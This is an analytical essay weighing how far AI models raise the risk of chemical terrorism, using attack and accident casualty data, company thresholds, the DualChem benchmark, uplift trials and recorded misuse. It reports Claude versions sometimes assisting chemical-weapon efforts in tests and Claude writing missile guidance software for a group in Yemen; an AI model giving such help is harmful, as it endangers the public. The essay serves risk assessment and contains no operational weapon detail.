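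Supporters of more work on chemistry can answer that the average leaves out an attack that has not happened yet. One chemical attack every ten years that killed 5,000 people would also add 500 deaths a year. But this answer depends on the size of a rare attack, and they criticise others for using the same reasoning to put pandemics first. They can still defend a middle rank for chemistry by arguing that chemical attacks are likelier than pandemics and potentially deadlier than most bombings, but that defence relies on severity as well as likelihood.

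Hersman and Nelson partly share Brobst's position, since they include improvised explosives among the neglected threats. They do not mention guns, and there may be a practical reason to leave them out. A gunman needs less technical help than someone making a bomb or a nerve agent, so a chatbot has less to add. Brobst disagrees, partly because AI could translate the manual for a captured heavy weapon and teach fighters to use the weapon.

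Another way to draw the line could be by how much a safeguard would hinder legitimate users. Brobst wants companies to restrict help with translating manuals for conventional weapons systems, but soldiers, historians and people who clear unexploded bombs have good reasons to ask for it. Very few people have a legitimate need for help with making sarin, so a company can refuse almost all such requests while hindering few legitimate users. Toxic industrial chemicals are more like conventional weapons in this respect, because many people ask about chlorine to do their jobs.

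## What attacks, wars and accidents show about scale

The figure of roughly 200 terrorist uses of chemicals in three decades comes from Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Nonstate Actors (POICN), a database that researchers compile from public reports. It covers people and groups outside government who had ideological motives, and leaves out ordinary criminals. According to the National Academies, it lists about 400 chemical incidents between 1990 and 2020, about three-quarters of all its cases. An incident can be a plot, an attempt to obtain a chemical, possession of one, or an attack, and about half were attacks.

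The death toll given earlier, at least 150 and possibly more than 900, averages 0.75 to about 4.5 deaths per attack. The attacks also injured between 2,400 and about 6,600 people, or 12 to 33 per attack. But the researchers could confirm a death in only about 12 per cent of attacks, or roughly 24, and an injury in about 40 per cent. If those 24 attacks account for the lower total of 150 deaths, they killed an average of about six people each.

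Many of the other attacks could hardly have killed anyone. Attackers used butyric acid, a foul-smelling irritant, in 24 of the attacks, chlorine in 27 and sarin in four. None of the 36 attacks in the United States came close to the worst ones abroad.

### Doubtful reports and disputed totals

The gap between 150 and 900 deaths comes partly from reports that nobody could verify. One of them, that the Khmer Rouge killed 200 people in a chemical attack in 1996, accounts for more than a quarter of the gap. Other attacks took place during insurgencies, and researchers disagree about whether to call them terrorism. The committee gave the most conservative figure as its lower bound and warned that this figure might be a serious undercount.

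The cause of death can also be unclear. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*, a 2025 review, counts 15 chlorine attacks by insurgents in Iraq in 2006 and 2007, with 115 people killed and more than 850 injured. The CIA officer who spoke to Bergen said that the blasts, not the gas, killed people in these attacks. If he is right, nearly all of the 115 deaths should be counted as deaths from ordinary bombings. That is a large correction, since the conservative total for all terrorist chemical attacks over three decades is only 150 deaths.

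The other main source is the Global Terrorism Database, which is compiled from media reports. *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents Collected by the Global Terrorism Database, 1970-2015* (Santos, El Zahran and colleagues, 2019) found 292 chemical incidents among 156,772 terrorist incidents, or about one in 540. The chemical incidents killed an average of seven people and injured 51, but those involving nerve agents killed an average of 224 and injured 1,622. The National Academies based their comparison of industrial chemicals with nerve agents on this research.

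The nerve agent average may mainly reflect a single attack by a state. It covers six incidents, about 2 per cent of the total, so it implies more than 1,300 deaths. Aum Shinrikyo's two sarin attacks killed about 20 people. The only known attack in those years that could account for most of the rest is the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, which most Western governments blame on the Syrian army. The paper's reference list includes a statement by Médecins Sans Frontières about mass poisoning in Syria that year, so Ghouta may be in the data.

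A second paper on the same database supports this suspicion. *Chemical Agent Use in Terrorist Events* (Tin and Ciottone, 2022) also counts 292 attacks, this time from 1970 to 2019, but only 284 deaths, or about one per attack. The averages in the earlier paper imply about 2,000 deaths. On the second paper's figures, nerve agents still look deadlier than industrial chemicals, but roughly ten times deadlier rather than hundreds of times, since Aum's two sarin attacks killed about ten people each.

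Chemical terrorism became rarer in the years before capable chatbots appeared. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) reports a peak of 32 incidents in 2016 and only three to five a year in 2020 and 2021. About half of the incidents in the Middle East and North Africa occurred in 2016 and 2017, when the Islamic State was losing its territory, so the group's defeat may explain much of the decline, though the paper doesn't settle the cause. Its casualty figures can't be used, because it gives a total of 44 deaths for the whole period but also lists a single attack that killed 200.

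Criminals with no ideological motive have killed at least as many people with poison as terrorists have, going by the lower count for terrorists. A related database attributes at least 230 deaths and 1,840 injuries to these criminals between 1990 and 2020, according to the National Academies. Their crimes belong in any estimate of how often people misuse poisons, but they provide little evidence of how many casualties a chemical attack could cause, because many of the killers had a grudge against one person.

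### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of what a capable group can do, and both sides of the dispute cite it as evidence. Shoko Asahara founded the cult in 1984. At its peak it had more than 10,000 followers in Japan and 30,000 in Russia and elsewhere, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. Asahara recruited doctors, lawyers and scientists from Japan's top universities as his closest aides. The cult used sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. It killed 27 people in all, some of them without chemicals.

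Published death tolls for the Tokyo sarin attack range from 12 to 14. Older medical papers give 12. Japanese officials later settled on 13, and a fourteenth victim died in 2020 after years of severe after-effects.

The injury figures vary much more because they measure different things. The police received 6,226 injury reports, according to *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives a figure of more than 5,800, which is the number of people who received benefits under a law for the cult's victims. A medical review, *What lessons can we learn from the Japanese sarin attacks?* (2005), says that more than 5,000 people sought medical attention, of whom 984 were moderately poisoned and 54 severely.

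The National Academies report also gives 1,050 as the total injured in the cult's sarin attacks. This is the sum of the 12 deaths, 54 severe cases and 984 moderate cases in Tokyo, so the figure presumably includes everyone there with more than slight poisoning, including the dead. Elsewhere the committee says the thousand or so less serious cases had "mild symptoms", while the medical review calls them moderate.

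About 4,000 of the people who went to Tokyo's hospitals were therefore slightly affected or only frightened. Some of those with mild cases may not have recovered, since support groups cited by ABC News say many survivors still had health problems and trauma thirty years later.

Sources also disagree about the Matsumoto casualties. The Japanese agency counts eight dead and 140 injured, based on criminal trial records, but other sources put the injured at about 660. The medical review reports about 600 people exposed, 58 hospitalized and seven dead, and says that everyone in hospital recovered. But one of the patients remained in a coma and died in 2008, which brought the toll to eight.

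#### "Even experts failed" and "they came close"

Sceptics conclude from this record that even well-funded experts can't kill many people with chemicals. *Lack of nerve gas* (spiked, 2002) points out that the cult had technical know-how, millions of pounds for equipment, and a home base in a highly industrialised country. It argues that other groups have little chance of doing as well, and quotes the judgement that "vests of dynamite do more damage".

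The opposite reading is that Tokyo was a near miss, as the National Academies' committee suggests. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, reached a similar view of the cult's potential after his team interviewed former members. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports his finding that the cult failed repeatedly with biological weapons but kept trying, and succeeded in making a chemical one. He concluded that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. Fox News's account of the same study described the cult's efforts as often bumbling and said the lesson was that even marginal groups can succeed with persistence and luck.

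Danzig's findings weaken the claim that experts failed, because Aum's expertise was patchy. Its leading biologist was a virologist trying to grow bacteria. The leaders ran the weapons programs themselves and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. A group with the same money and better management might have done more harm.

However, Danzig also called the Japanese police "remarkably lax", and even their occasional attention made the cult shelve its programs several times. A lawyer for the victims told ABC News that the police could have prevented the subway attack if they had connected the cult to its earlier crimes. Few groups today could count on several years of such lax policing. So Aum was luckier than most groups would be but less competent than it might have been, and a single case can't show which mattered more.

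If all 54 severely poisoned patients in Tokyo had died, the death toll would have been about 66, or 1,050 if all 984 moderately poisoned patients had died too. To kill two thousand people, the attack would have had to be about 150 times as deadly as it was. These figures are not an upper limit, because a better-executed attack would have poisoned more people severely. But the "significantly larger number of casualties" that the committee thought possible could mean a few dozen more deaths or a few hundred.

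The response also affected the toll. According to the National Academies, the police research institute had identified sarin by 11 a.m. on the day of the attack but had not told the hospitals, which learned of it from television. A doctor who had treated the Matsumoto victims recognised the symptoms on the news and told the Tokyo hospitals they were treating sarin poisoning. According to the medical review, the hospitals still responded reasonably quickly. A city with fewer hospitals, or without a doctor who had seen sarin poisoning nine months earlier, might have lost more people.

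More than 900 members of the Peoples Temple cult died at Jonestown in Guyana in 1978, mostly from cyanide, after their leader Jim Jones ordered them to take it. The National Academies committee notes that apocalyptic cults have caused most of the deaths from chemicals used by non-state actors, usually among their own members. Jonestown shows that a poison can kill hundreds of people in a day when the killers already control the victims, but it provides very little evidence about attacks on strangers.

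### Armies and governments

States have used chemical weapons on a scale that no terrorist group has approached. Common estimates are that gas caused more than a million casualties in the First World War, including about 90,000 deaths, or roughly one casualty in fourteen. These totals cover more than three years of fighting on several fronts, and the Russian share is especially uncertain. Single attacks killed far fewer people. Wartime accounts reported 5,000 dead in the first large chlorine attack, near Ypres in April 1915, but later historians have put the number closer to a thousand.

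Iraq used mustard and nerve agents against Iran for much of their 1980–1988 war. A 1991 American intelligence estimate put Iranian casualties from these agents above 50,000, and Iranian figures are higher. These totals again cover a long campaign and combine the dead with the injured.

The attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988 is more useful for judging how many people a chemical attack can kill, because it was one operation against people with almost no protection. The usual figure is 5,000 dead. Human Rights Watch gave a minimum of 3,200, the number of victims' names that researchers had collected from survivors. Mueller disputes the higher figure, and conventional weapons caused some of the deaths. If the count of names is roughly right and gas caused most of the deaths, Halabja shows that a single chemical attack can kill thousands.

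Estimates of the death toll at Ghouta differ by a factor of five. The US government said that the attack killed 1,429 people, British intelligence said at least 350, and French intelligence counted at least 281 in the videos it had examined. Médecins Sans Frontières reported that hospitals it supported had received about 3,600 patients with neurotoxic symptoms in less than three hours, of whom 355 died. United Nations inspectors confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had used it. The Syrian government and Russia blamed the rebels.

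These figures don't necessarily contradict one another, because the French and British numbers are minimums and the hospitals counted only patients who reached them. The American number is the outlier, and the US government never published the evidence behind it in enough detail for others to check. A cautious estimate is that the attack killed several hundred people and may have killed more than a thousand.

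A single hospital's records cover only a small part of an attack. United Nations investigators believe the sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 killed more than 80 people, but one charity hospital admitted 17 patients. *Acute Health Effects and Outcome Following Sarin Gas Attacks in Khan Shaykhun* reports that all 17 were short of oxygen and 16 were in unstable condition. Anyone estimating the number of serious injuries has to combine partial records like these in the middle of a war.

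Syria also provides the best evidence on industrial chemicals as weapons. More than 90 per cent of the chemical attacks in the civil war used them, mainly chlorine, according to scholars cited by the National Academies. Most chlorine attacks killed few people or none. In 2023, the OPCW's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out one of the deadliest, which killed 43 people in the town of Douma in April 2018. Syria and Russia said the attack had been staged.

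More recent experience in Ukraine is similar. In July 2025 the Dutch defence minister said that intelligence linked at least three Ukrainian deaths directly to Russian chemical weapons, while more than 2,500 soldiers had reported symptoms. Ukraine alleges that Russia has used such weapons thousands of times. According to Dutch and German intelligence, Russia used them mainly to drive soldiers out of their trenches so that ordinary weapons could kill them. Russia denies using chemical weapons.

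This record can be read as evidence that chemical attacks by small groups would kill limited numbers of people. If an air force that attacks towns with chlorine over several years usually kills a few people at a time, a small group with the same chemical seems unlikely to kill thousands. The inference has some force because states had more material and better means of delivery than any terrorist group. But governments often used chlorine to frighten people into leaving or to force fighters into the open, and they had bombs for killing. A group that wanted only to kill as many people as possible would make different choices.

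The Halabja and Ghouta attacks are not evidence that a small group could use nerve agents on that scale, because a small group lacks the advantages that let governments do so.

### Bhopal

The deadliest release of an industrial chemical in history was an accident. On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal and spread through the crowded neighbourhoods around it. The National Academies committee reports more than 3,700 deaths and perhaps 20,000 injuries.

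The death toll from the Bhopal gas leak depends on which later deaths are counted. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, and the Indian government later used a figure of 5,295 in court. Amnesty International estimated in 2004 that between 7,000 and 10,000 people died within days and another 15,000 in the following years. Later deaths are hard to attribute to the leak because people who live near an old chemical plant in a poor district die early for many reasons. The number who died in the first days is also uncertain because families and officials buried or cremated many bodies quickly, and some victims had never appeared in any official record.

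The range for injuries is even wider. In 2006 the Indian government told a court that the leak had injured 558,125 people, nearly thirty times the committee's figure. Most had minor or temporary injuries. About 3,900 had severe and permanent disabilities, which is the more informative number for comparing the leak with other disasters.

Bhopal shows that an industrial chemical can kill thousands of people, but it is weaker evidence about attacks. Nobody was trying to cause the disaster, so it doesn't show how often someone who tried would succeed. The plant was in poor repair, residents had no useful warning, and doctors did not know at first what they were treating. Many countries tightened their rules on chemical plants afterwards. Bhopal is also an extreme case among accidents, much as Tokyo is among terrorist attacks. According to the National Academies, chemical releases in the United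 States from accidents, transport and natural events caused nearly a hundred deaths and almost 2,000 injuries between 2012 and 2022. Together, they killed fewer than a thirtieth as many people as Bhopal.

### The events against the policy thresholds

The last two columns of the table apply California's threshold and OpenAI's. None of the events involved an AI model, so the table compares only their size.

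| Event | Deaths | Other people harmed | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries? | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto, 1994 (terrorism) | 8 | 58 admitted to hospital | Possibly | No |
| Tokyo, 1995 (terrorism) | 12 to 14 | 54 severely and 984 moderately poisoned | Probably | No |
| Douma, 2018 (state) | 43 | Dozens | Probably | No |
| Ghouta, 2013 (state) | 281 to 1,429 | About 3,600 treated at some hospitals | Yes | Unclear |
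| Halabja, 1988 (state) | 3,200 to 5,000 | Thousands | Yes | Yes, if gas caused most of the deaths |
| Bhopal, 1984 (accident) | 3,787 to 10,000 in the early counts | About 3,900 with severe permanent injuries | Yes | Yes |

The Tokyo attack narrowly passes California's threshold, the lower of the two, with the 12 deaths and 54 severe cases in the medical review adding up to 66. If a regulator decided that a third of the severe cases were not serious injuries, the total would fall to 48 and the attack would not count as a catastrophe under California's law. If the regulator counted moderate poisoning as serious, the total would be over a thousand, still short of the thousands required by OpenAI's threshold.

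It is unclear whether Matsumoto meets the lower threshold. Eight people died, so it would also need 43 serious injuries, and that depends on how ill the 58 hospital patients were. It is similarly unclear whether Ghouta meets the higher threshold. Even the American estimate of deaths is below two thousand, but some of the 3,600 patients may have been gravely injured, and nobody has published a count of those who were.

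The great majority of terrorist attacks in the databases fall below both thresholds. Nothing in the table comes close to the damage Anthropic has in mind for novel weapons. Governments have reported more than seven million deaths from COVID-19, while gas killed about 90,000 people in all of the First World War.

Of the two events that pass the higher threshold, one involved an air force and the other a large industrial plant. A small group can't acquire an air force, but it might be able to cause something like Bhopal on purpose. The historical record contains the least evidence about this possibility. The National Academies committee cites research that identified 21 reported attacks on chemical facilities over about forty years. None caused a disaster on that scale, but 21 cases are too few to rule one out, and most of the attackers may not have wanted one. The committee recommended that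 the US government explicitly include in its strategy the danger that employees might carry out or assist such an attack.

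## Whether AI adds much when toxic chemicals are already available

Many of the chemicals that terrorists have used can be bought openly without help from AI. Some critics conclude that AI adds little to the danger of a chemical attack. They compare what happens with AI to what would have happened without it. If an attacker can almost certainly get a chemical without a model, using one can barely improve their chances of getting it.

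The availability of toxic chemicals is a good argument that AI adds little to terrorists' ability to acquire them. Terrorists were using industrial chemicals long before capable chatbots existed. According to the National Academies committee, most people who set out to make a chemical weapon managed to acquire a chemical and make some sort of weapon with it.

Yet most of the perpetrators killed nobody. Some, such as those who released foul-smelling irritants, may not have been trying to kill. But others had a poison and meant to kill, so lack of access can't have stopped them. An attacker also has to choose a chemical over a gun or a bomb, get enough of it, handle it safely, release it effectively and keep the plan secret. AI advice might help with some of these tasks.

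Suppose a plot has a 90 per cent chance of getting its chemical, a 50 per cent chance of handling it without an accident, and a 10 per cent chance of using it effectively. If the three are independent, the plot succeeds 4.5 per cent of the time. An AI model that guaranteed the plot its chemical would raise this only to 5 per cent, but one that doubled the chance of using it effectively would raise it to 9 per cent. If the plot had only a 1 per cent chance of getting the chemical, the same doubling would raise its chance of success only from 0.05 to 0.1 per cent. So advice about the other steps can increase a plot's chance of success more when the chemical is easy to get.

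A model may not be able to give such advice, and attackers may not lack it. A chatbot can't supply a large stock of a chemical or reliable accomplices, or make the police less attentive. The National Academies committee's figures suggest that some kind of support matters. Of 78 identified organisations that pursued chemical weapons, 28 used one (36 per cent), compared with eight of 38 individuals (21 per cent). The comparison is weak evidence, because the numbers are small and in many attacks nobody knows who was responsible. An individual with a good model has something like a knowledgeable colleague, but still lacks an organisation's money, premises and recruits.

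Few known perpetrators were chemists. Of the 58 people whose field of study the committee could find, nine had studied chemistry or a related subject such as pharmacology. A model could therefore supply knowledge that many perpetrators lacked. But people without training may have chosen crude attacks because these require none, and a model would add little to such attacks.

AI could also affect whether people attempt a chemical attack at all. The committee lists several reasons why terrorists usually avoid unconventional weapons, including habit, a belief that such weapons are too difficult to develop, and fear of harming themselves. A chatbot that sounds confident might weaken the last two even if its advice were bad, which would lead to more attempts but not necessarily to more deaths. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, a researcher who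 interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram quotes one of the group's commanders as saying that "trial and error can kill you" and that AI "gives you accuracy". The group's uses of AI described in the article all involved conventional weapons and tactics, but people who work with poisons have at least as much reason to fear trial and error.

### The National Academies' judgement in 2024

The National Academies committee considered AI briefly in 2024 and was not very worried about it. It focused mainly on design software that predicts the properties of compounds before anyone has made them. The committee accepted that such tools "significantly lower barriers to entry" for designing highly toxic compounds. But an attacker would still have to make the compound and keep it under control until the attack. The committee thought this was already hard with known chemicals and harder with new ones,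 whose properties nobody has studied.

It gave three reasons why terrorists were unlikely to use the design tools:

- they had little incentive, because other highly toxic chemicals were easier to get;
- they had limited access to specialised AI;
- they had limited access to the materials needed to make the compounds.

The committee concluded that people were unlikely to turn predicted structures into weapons within about five years. That period runs until roughly 2029, so it is too early to tell whether the committee was right.

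The point about incentives holds as well in 2026 as it did in 2024. It applies the counterfactual argument to new compounds, and better software does not make the older chemicals harder to get. The point about materials also still holds, because designing a compound does not supply the chemicals needed to make it.

AI may nevertheless help people buy things. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a procurement manager in Russia who used Claude to find suppliers and draft documents for goods under European trade controls. None of the goods was a toxic chemical, and the manager was apparently a professional buyer, so the case shows only that determined people already use AI for purchasing.

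The point about access to AI is now the most outdated. Many people can use strong general-purpose models, and anyone can download and run the open-weight ones. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard's Belfer Center, estimates in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that open models stay about six months behind the best closed ones. His estimate covers general capability, not skill at designing molecules. But the chat interfaces described in the International AI Safety Report 2026 may also widen access to specialised chemical software.

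The committee also wrote that language models had "modest" safeguards, but that it was unclear whether the models would make chemical terrorism more effective, because the information about chemistry on the web was so poor. This doubt was reasonable if a model could do little more than repeat its training data, but it is weaker if models can now answer questions that people with chemistry degrees cannot.

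The three reasons and the five-year outlook concern only new compounds designed by software. They don't cover someone who asks a chatbot for help with a well-known poison, so the committee did not predict that AI would be useless to chemical terrorists until 2029.

Even a highly toxic new compound would harm only the people it reached, so it would not by itself remove the limits on an attack's size.

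### What DualChem measured

The most direct evidence on chemistry comes from DualChem, a test of AI models. Scale AI, an American data and AI services company, announced the test on 28 October 2026. It is the first product of the company's research agreement with CAISSI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing. Government specialists helped decide what the test should cover (Sehwag 2026, *Introducing DualChem*).

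DualChem has 600 questions about laboratory chemistry, from designing molecules to purifying and checking the result. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise approved each one. Either an honest researcher or someone with a harmful purpose could plausibly have asked any of them, and none is openly malicious.

Scale AI tested more than 30 models on the questions. On average they answered about 50 per cent correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. The company also gave questions to people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32 per cent without AI and about 48 per cent with it. DualChem presents this 16-percentage-point gain as a measure of uplift.

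Chemistry graduates are roughly the right people to test, because Anthropic and OpenAI assume a basic technical background in their thresholds for known weapons. Getting 50% more answers correct is a large improvement for them. It also makes the National Academies committee's doubt about language models seem outdated, since a model that had only learned the web's mistakes would be unlikely to help chemistry graduates this much.

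Sehwag does not say in the announcement how many people took part, or whether those without AI could search the internet. If they had to rely on memory, some of the 16-point gain may be help that any search engine would have given them, which would not count as uplift in the strict sense.

The participants with AI also scored slightly below the average model working alone, and far below the best one. They may have had a weaker model, or they may have overruled correct answers and accepted wrong ones. Someone who can't tell a model's good advice from its bad gets less help from it than its test score suggests, and in chemistry bad advice can injure the person who follows it.

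A score on separate questions is hard to convert into a chance of completing a project. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has five independent steps, each as hard as a typical question, and that one mistake ruins it. A graduate who gets 32 per cent of steps right would complete about one project in 300. With AI, the same graduate would get 48 per cent right and complete about one in 39. AI would make success more than seven times as likely, but the project would still fail about 97 per cent of the time. Real projects allow second attempts, which helps the attacker, but they also require physical work that written questions cannot test.

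DualChem is mainly relevant to attackers who want to make or modify a chemical themselves. It is much less relevant to someone who plans to use an industrial chemical unaltered, because that person can skip most of the laboratory work the questions cover. The best chemical evidence of uplift therefore concerns warfare agents and other poisons that are hard to get. The counterfactual argument, that AI adds little because toxic chemicals are already available, was never strong for these poisons, and DualChem barely weakens it for chemicals on the market.

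Scale AI also found that models often answered questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. The models' danger ratings matched the experts' only weakly. Since every question had a plausible legitimate use, some of those answers may have been appropriate, and a model that refused every question would have been little use to chemists.

Anthropic has reported a clearer failure in its own tests, which involved no real attacker. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the company found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes assisted efforts to develop chemical weapons "in small ways" when they operated a computer in certain settings. This result shows that the models will sometimes help, but it doesn't establish that their help provides any uplift, because a model could assist with something the user would have managed anyway.

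### From written answers to laboratory work

Biology has better experiments, which show why a good written answer is not the same as a finished weapon. *LLM novice uplift on dual-use in silico biology tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biological tasks done at a computer. Some tasks took up to 13 hours. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and on three of these the novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, much as in DualChem.

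Anthropic got a similar result in its trials of written plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People with an unrestricted Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average, against 25 per cent for those with only the internet. But every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

The advantage disappeared in a laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that between June and August 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for a series of tasks resembling the work of building a virus. The whole series was completed by 5.2 per cent of those with AI and 6.6 per cent of those without it. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three-quarters of the time (*P* = 0.759).

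The two groups were about equal in size, so those percentages amount to roughly four people with AI and five without. A trial with so few successes can't detect a moderate effect on completion. If ten people had finished with AI and five without it, AI would have doubled the success rate, but the difference still wouldn't have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but the models could still have given some help.

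Some of this probably applies to chemistry, where a novice with excellent instructions can still fail in the lab. So DualChem's 16 points don't imply a 16-point rise in the chance of making a chemical weapon.

But the trial doesn't show how large the gap between advice and practice is in chemistry. Making a virus involves keeping living cells healthy, and chemical work has different difficulties. The participants were novices, whereas a chemistry graduate might have enough practical skill to use good advice. The models were also more than a year old by the time Scale AI announced DualChem. Most importantly, an attacker who uses a purchased industrial chemical may not need a laboratory, and a laboratory trial would then be almost irrelevant to the attack.

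The practical barrier may also fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of chatbots' advice. In the LessWrong post *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a chemist points to the move towards self-driving laboratories, in which machines carry out experiments with little human handling. These laboratories could do some of the work that novices do badly, though their owners could still check who was using them and for what. Checking on a person working in private is harder.

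There is moderate evidence that AI helps people think through how to make their own chemicals, but almost none on whether it helps them do the physical work. For industrial chemicals, it is hard to imagine an experiment that would settle whether AI helps, because the most important thing to test would be the attack itself.

### Recorded misuse

If AI were already adding much to chemical terrorism, there should be cases. The closest example Casper gave the Harvard Gazette comes from India, where he says attackers consulted AI models about making poisons such as ricin. He connects this with an attack, presumably the November 2025 car bombing near the Red Fort in Delhi, in which no poison hurt anyone. Ricin is also a toxin, so the case is only partly a chemical one. It shows that people with violent intentions have asked AI about poisons, but not that the answers helped them. Casper says only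 that "some amount of capability is there".

AI developers can see misuse that never reaches the police, and Anthropic has published the fullest account of it. Its September 2026 report sorts the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 into seven kinds of harm, which include biological misuse and conventional weapons but not chemical weapons.

Two of the five biological cases are close to chemistry. In one, a state-supported researcher compiled an atlas of the small proteins found in venoms and used AI to optimise molecules that might paralyse people or relieve pain. In the other, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national program and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic says the people in its biological cases are working scientists, and it does not claim they intended harm. Both projects had state backing, so we can learn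 little from them about terrorists.

Several things could explain why the report has no chemical cases. People may not have asked Claude for such help, or Claude may have refused, leaving nothing to investigate. Anthropic's monitoring may be worse at detecting dangerous chemistry. The company also chose the most notable and novel cases, so it may have found minor chemical ones and left them out.

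About one in 540 incidents in the Global Terrorism Database involved chemicals. At that rate, the eleven AI-assisted plots that the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism counted would include about 0.02 chemical plots, so finding none would be the most likely result whether or not AI helped chemical attackers. The calculation is rough because the database counts attacks rather than plots, but the expected number would have to be far higher for the absence of chemical cases to be informative.

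There are more cases involving conventional weapons, and they show more clearly what people get from AI. Anthropic describes six, of which three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. When a test launch apparently failed, the group asked Claude why within hours. A group working on a chemical weapon might also want quick explanations of its failures.

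The comparison has limits, because a model can write, test and correct software by itself, while making a chemical takes physical work. The people in the weapons software cases also had relevant expertise and hardware before they turned to Claude. If chemical misuse followed the same pattern, AI would help groups that already had chemists more than it helped people starting from nothing. Company thresholds for known weapons would then be aimed mainly at the wrong people, since they are written around those with only basic training.

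Former members of Boko Haram described similarly modest gains. They said the group had used AI since 2023 to work out how to use captured weapons, make bombs more lethal and learn from failed attacks. The researcher says in Homeland Security Newswire that none of these uses has yet produced the kind of mass-casualty attack that AI safety specialists fear, but warns that small improvements can add up to new abilities, citing the former members' account of how AI helped them learn to arm drones. These accounts are the members' own recollections, and there is no way to test whether the attacks would have been less effective without AI.

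Homeland Security Newswire's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient and accessible, but finds limited evidence that it significantly improves a group's ability to carry out attacks. According to the article, terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. That preference makes them less likely to choose exotic new agents than industrial chemicals, which are cheap and accessible, though for most purposes a bomb is more reliable than either.

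*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and that propaganda and recruitment will be among the areas most affected. Better recruitment could help terrorists make chemical weapons if it brought in a chemist, but that uplift would be very indirect, and no test of a model's chemistry ability would detect it.

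### The Belfer Center's forecast

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which appeared on 15 October 2026, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues try to predict what the first major case will look like. A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. The paper covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks, examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to one, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

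A "major" event here means one that causes more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that these figures came from laws on frontier AI, and California's law uses the same ones. The threshold is low compared with the casualties at issue in the dispute over chemical weapons, and the Tokyo subway attack would probably meet it. The forecast could therefore come true without anyone having shown that a chemical attack can kill thousands.

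Casper expects the first major attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. Developers of closed models control all access to them, so they can combine several layers of protection and watch for suspicious users. Developers have far less control over an open model once people have downloaded it. If Casper is right, the most careful companies' thresholds and safeguards will have little effect on the first attack, however much those companies prioritize chemical risks.

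He thinks that "something's eventually going to happen", and that the trends suggest credible risks within a year or two, if not already. But his confidence is mostly about cyberattacks, where real incidents have shown what models can do. He says biological and chemical terrorism are more uncertain because there is less open research and there has been no major incident so far. Since the forecast covers all three, a billion-dollar cyberattack would fulfil it without resolving the question about chemical weapons.

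### Frequency and the casualty ceiling

The evidence that AI will make small chemical attacks more frequent is indirect, but it is stronger than the evidence that AI will make the worst attacks larger. DualChem suggests that AI can help people with a modest chemical education answer questions they would otherwise get wrong. Terrorists already use AI in other kinds of attack, and at least a few people with violent aims have asked it about poisons. Most past perpetrators had no known training in chemistry. Together, these findings make it plausible that AI will enable some attempts that would not otherwise have happened and help some attacks succeed that would otherwise have failed.

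Nobody has yet shown that AI has increased the number of chemical attacks. A count that ends in 2021 found only three to five a year by then, and a modest change is hard to detect in numbers this small. At five a year, the expected total over three years is 15. If AI increased the rate by a fifth, the expected total would be 18, but random variation alone would often produce that many. A real effect could go unnoticed for a decade, and a run of bad years could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

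Anthropic reached a similar view in a Risk Report on its models up to Claude Opus 4.6. It thought, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI could materially raise the likelihood of chemical and biological attacks. But it judged chemical weapons less likely than biological ones to allow catastrophic harm attributable to AI, because an attacker would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks, giving the authorities chances to notice. This reasoning is fair for attackers who make their own chemicals, but it applies less well to the release of a large industrial stock, which could cause a disaster in a single attack.

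AI could also make large attacks more common without making the worst possible attack deadlier, for example by giving reliable advice to a group as well funded as Aum Shinrikyo. This seems to be the most serious effect that present evidence makes plausible, and it depends on a rare kind of attacker, one that has ample resources and mainly lacks knowledge.

AI would raise the ceiling on casualties only if it helped a small group obtain or release far more of a chemical than such groups have managed before. DualChem's questions do not test whether AI can do this, and no published misuse case comes close to it. The chance that an existing industrial stock will cause a disaster depends more on who can reach it and how well its owners protect it than on a model's chemistry capabilities.

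## Whether chemical risk deserves the same priority as biological risk

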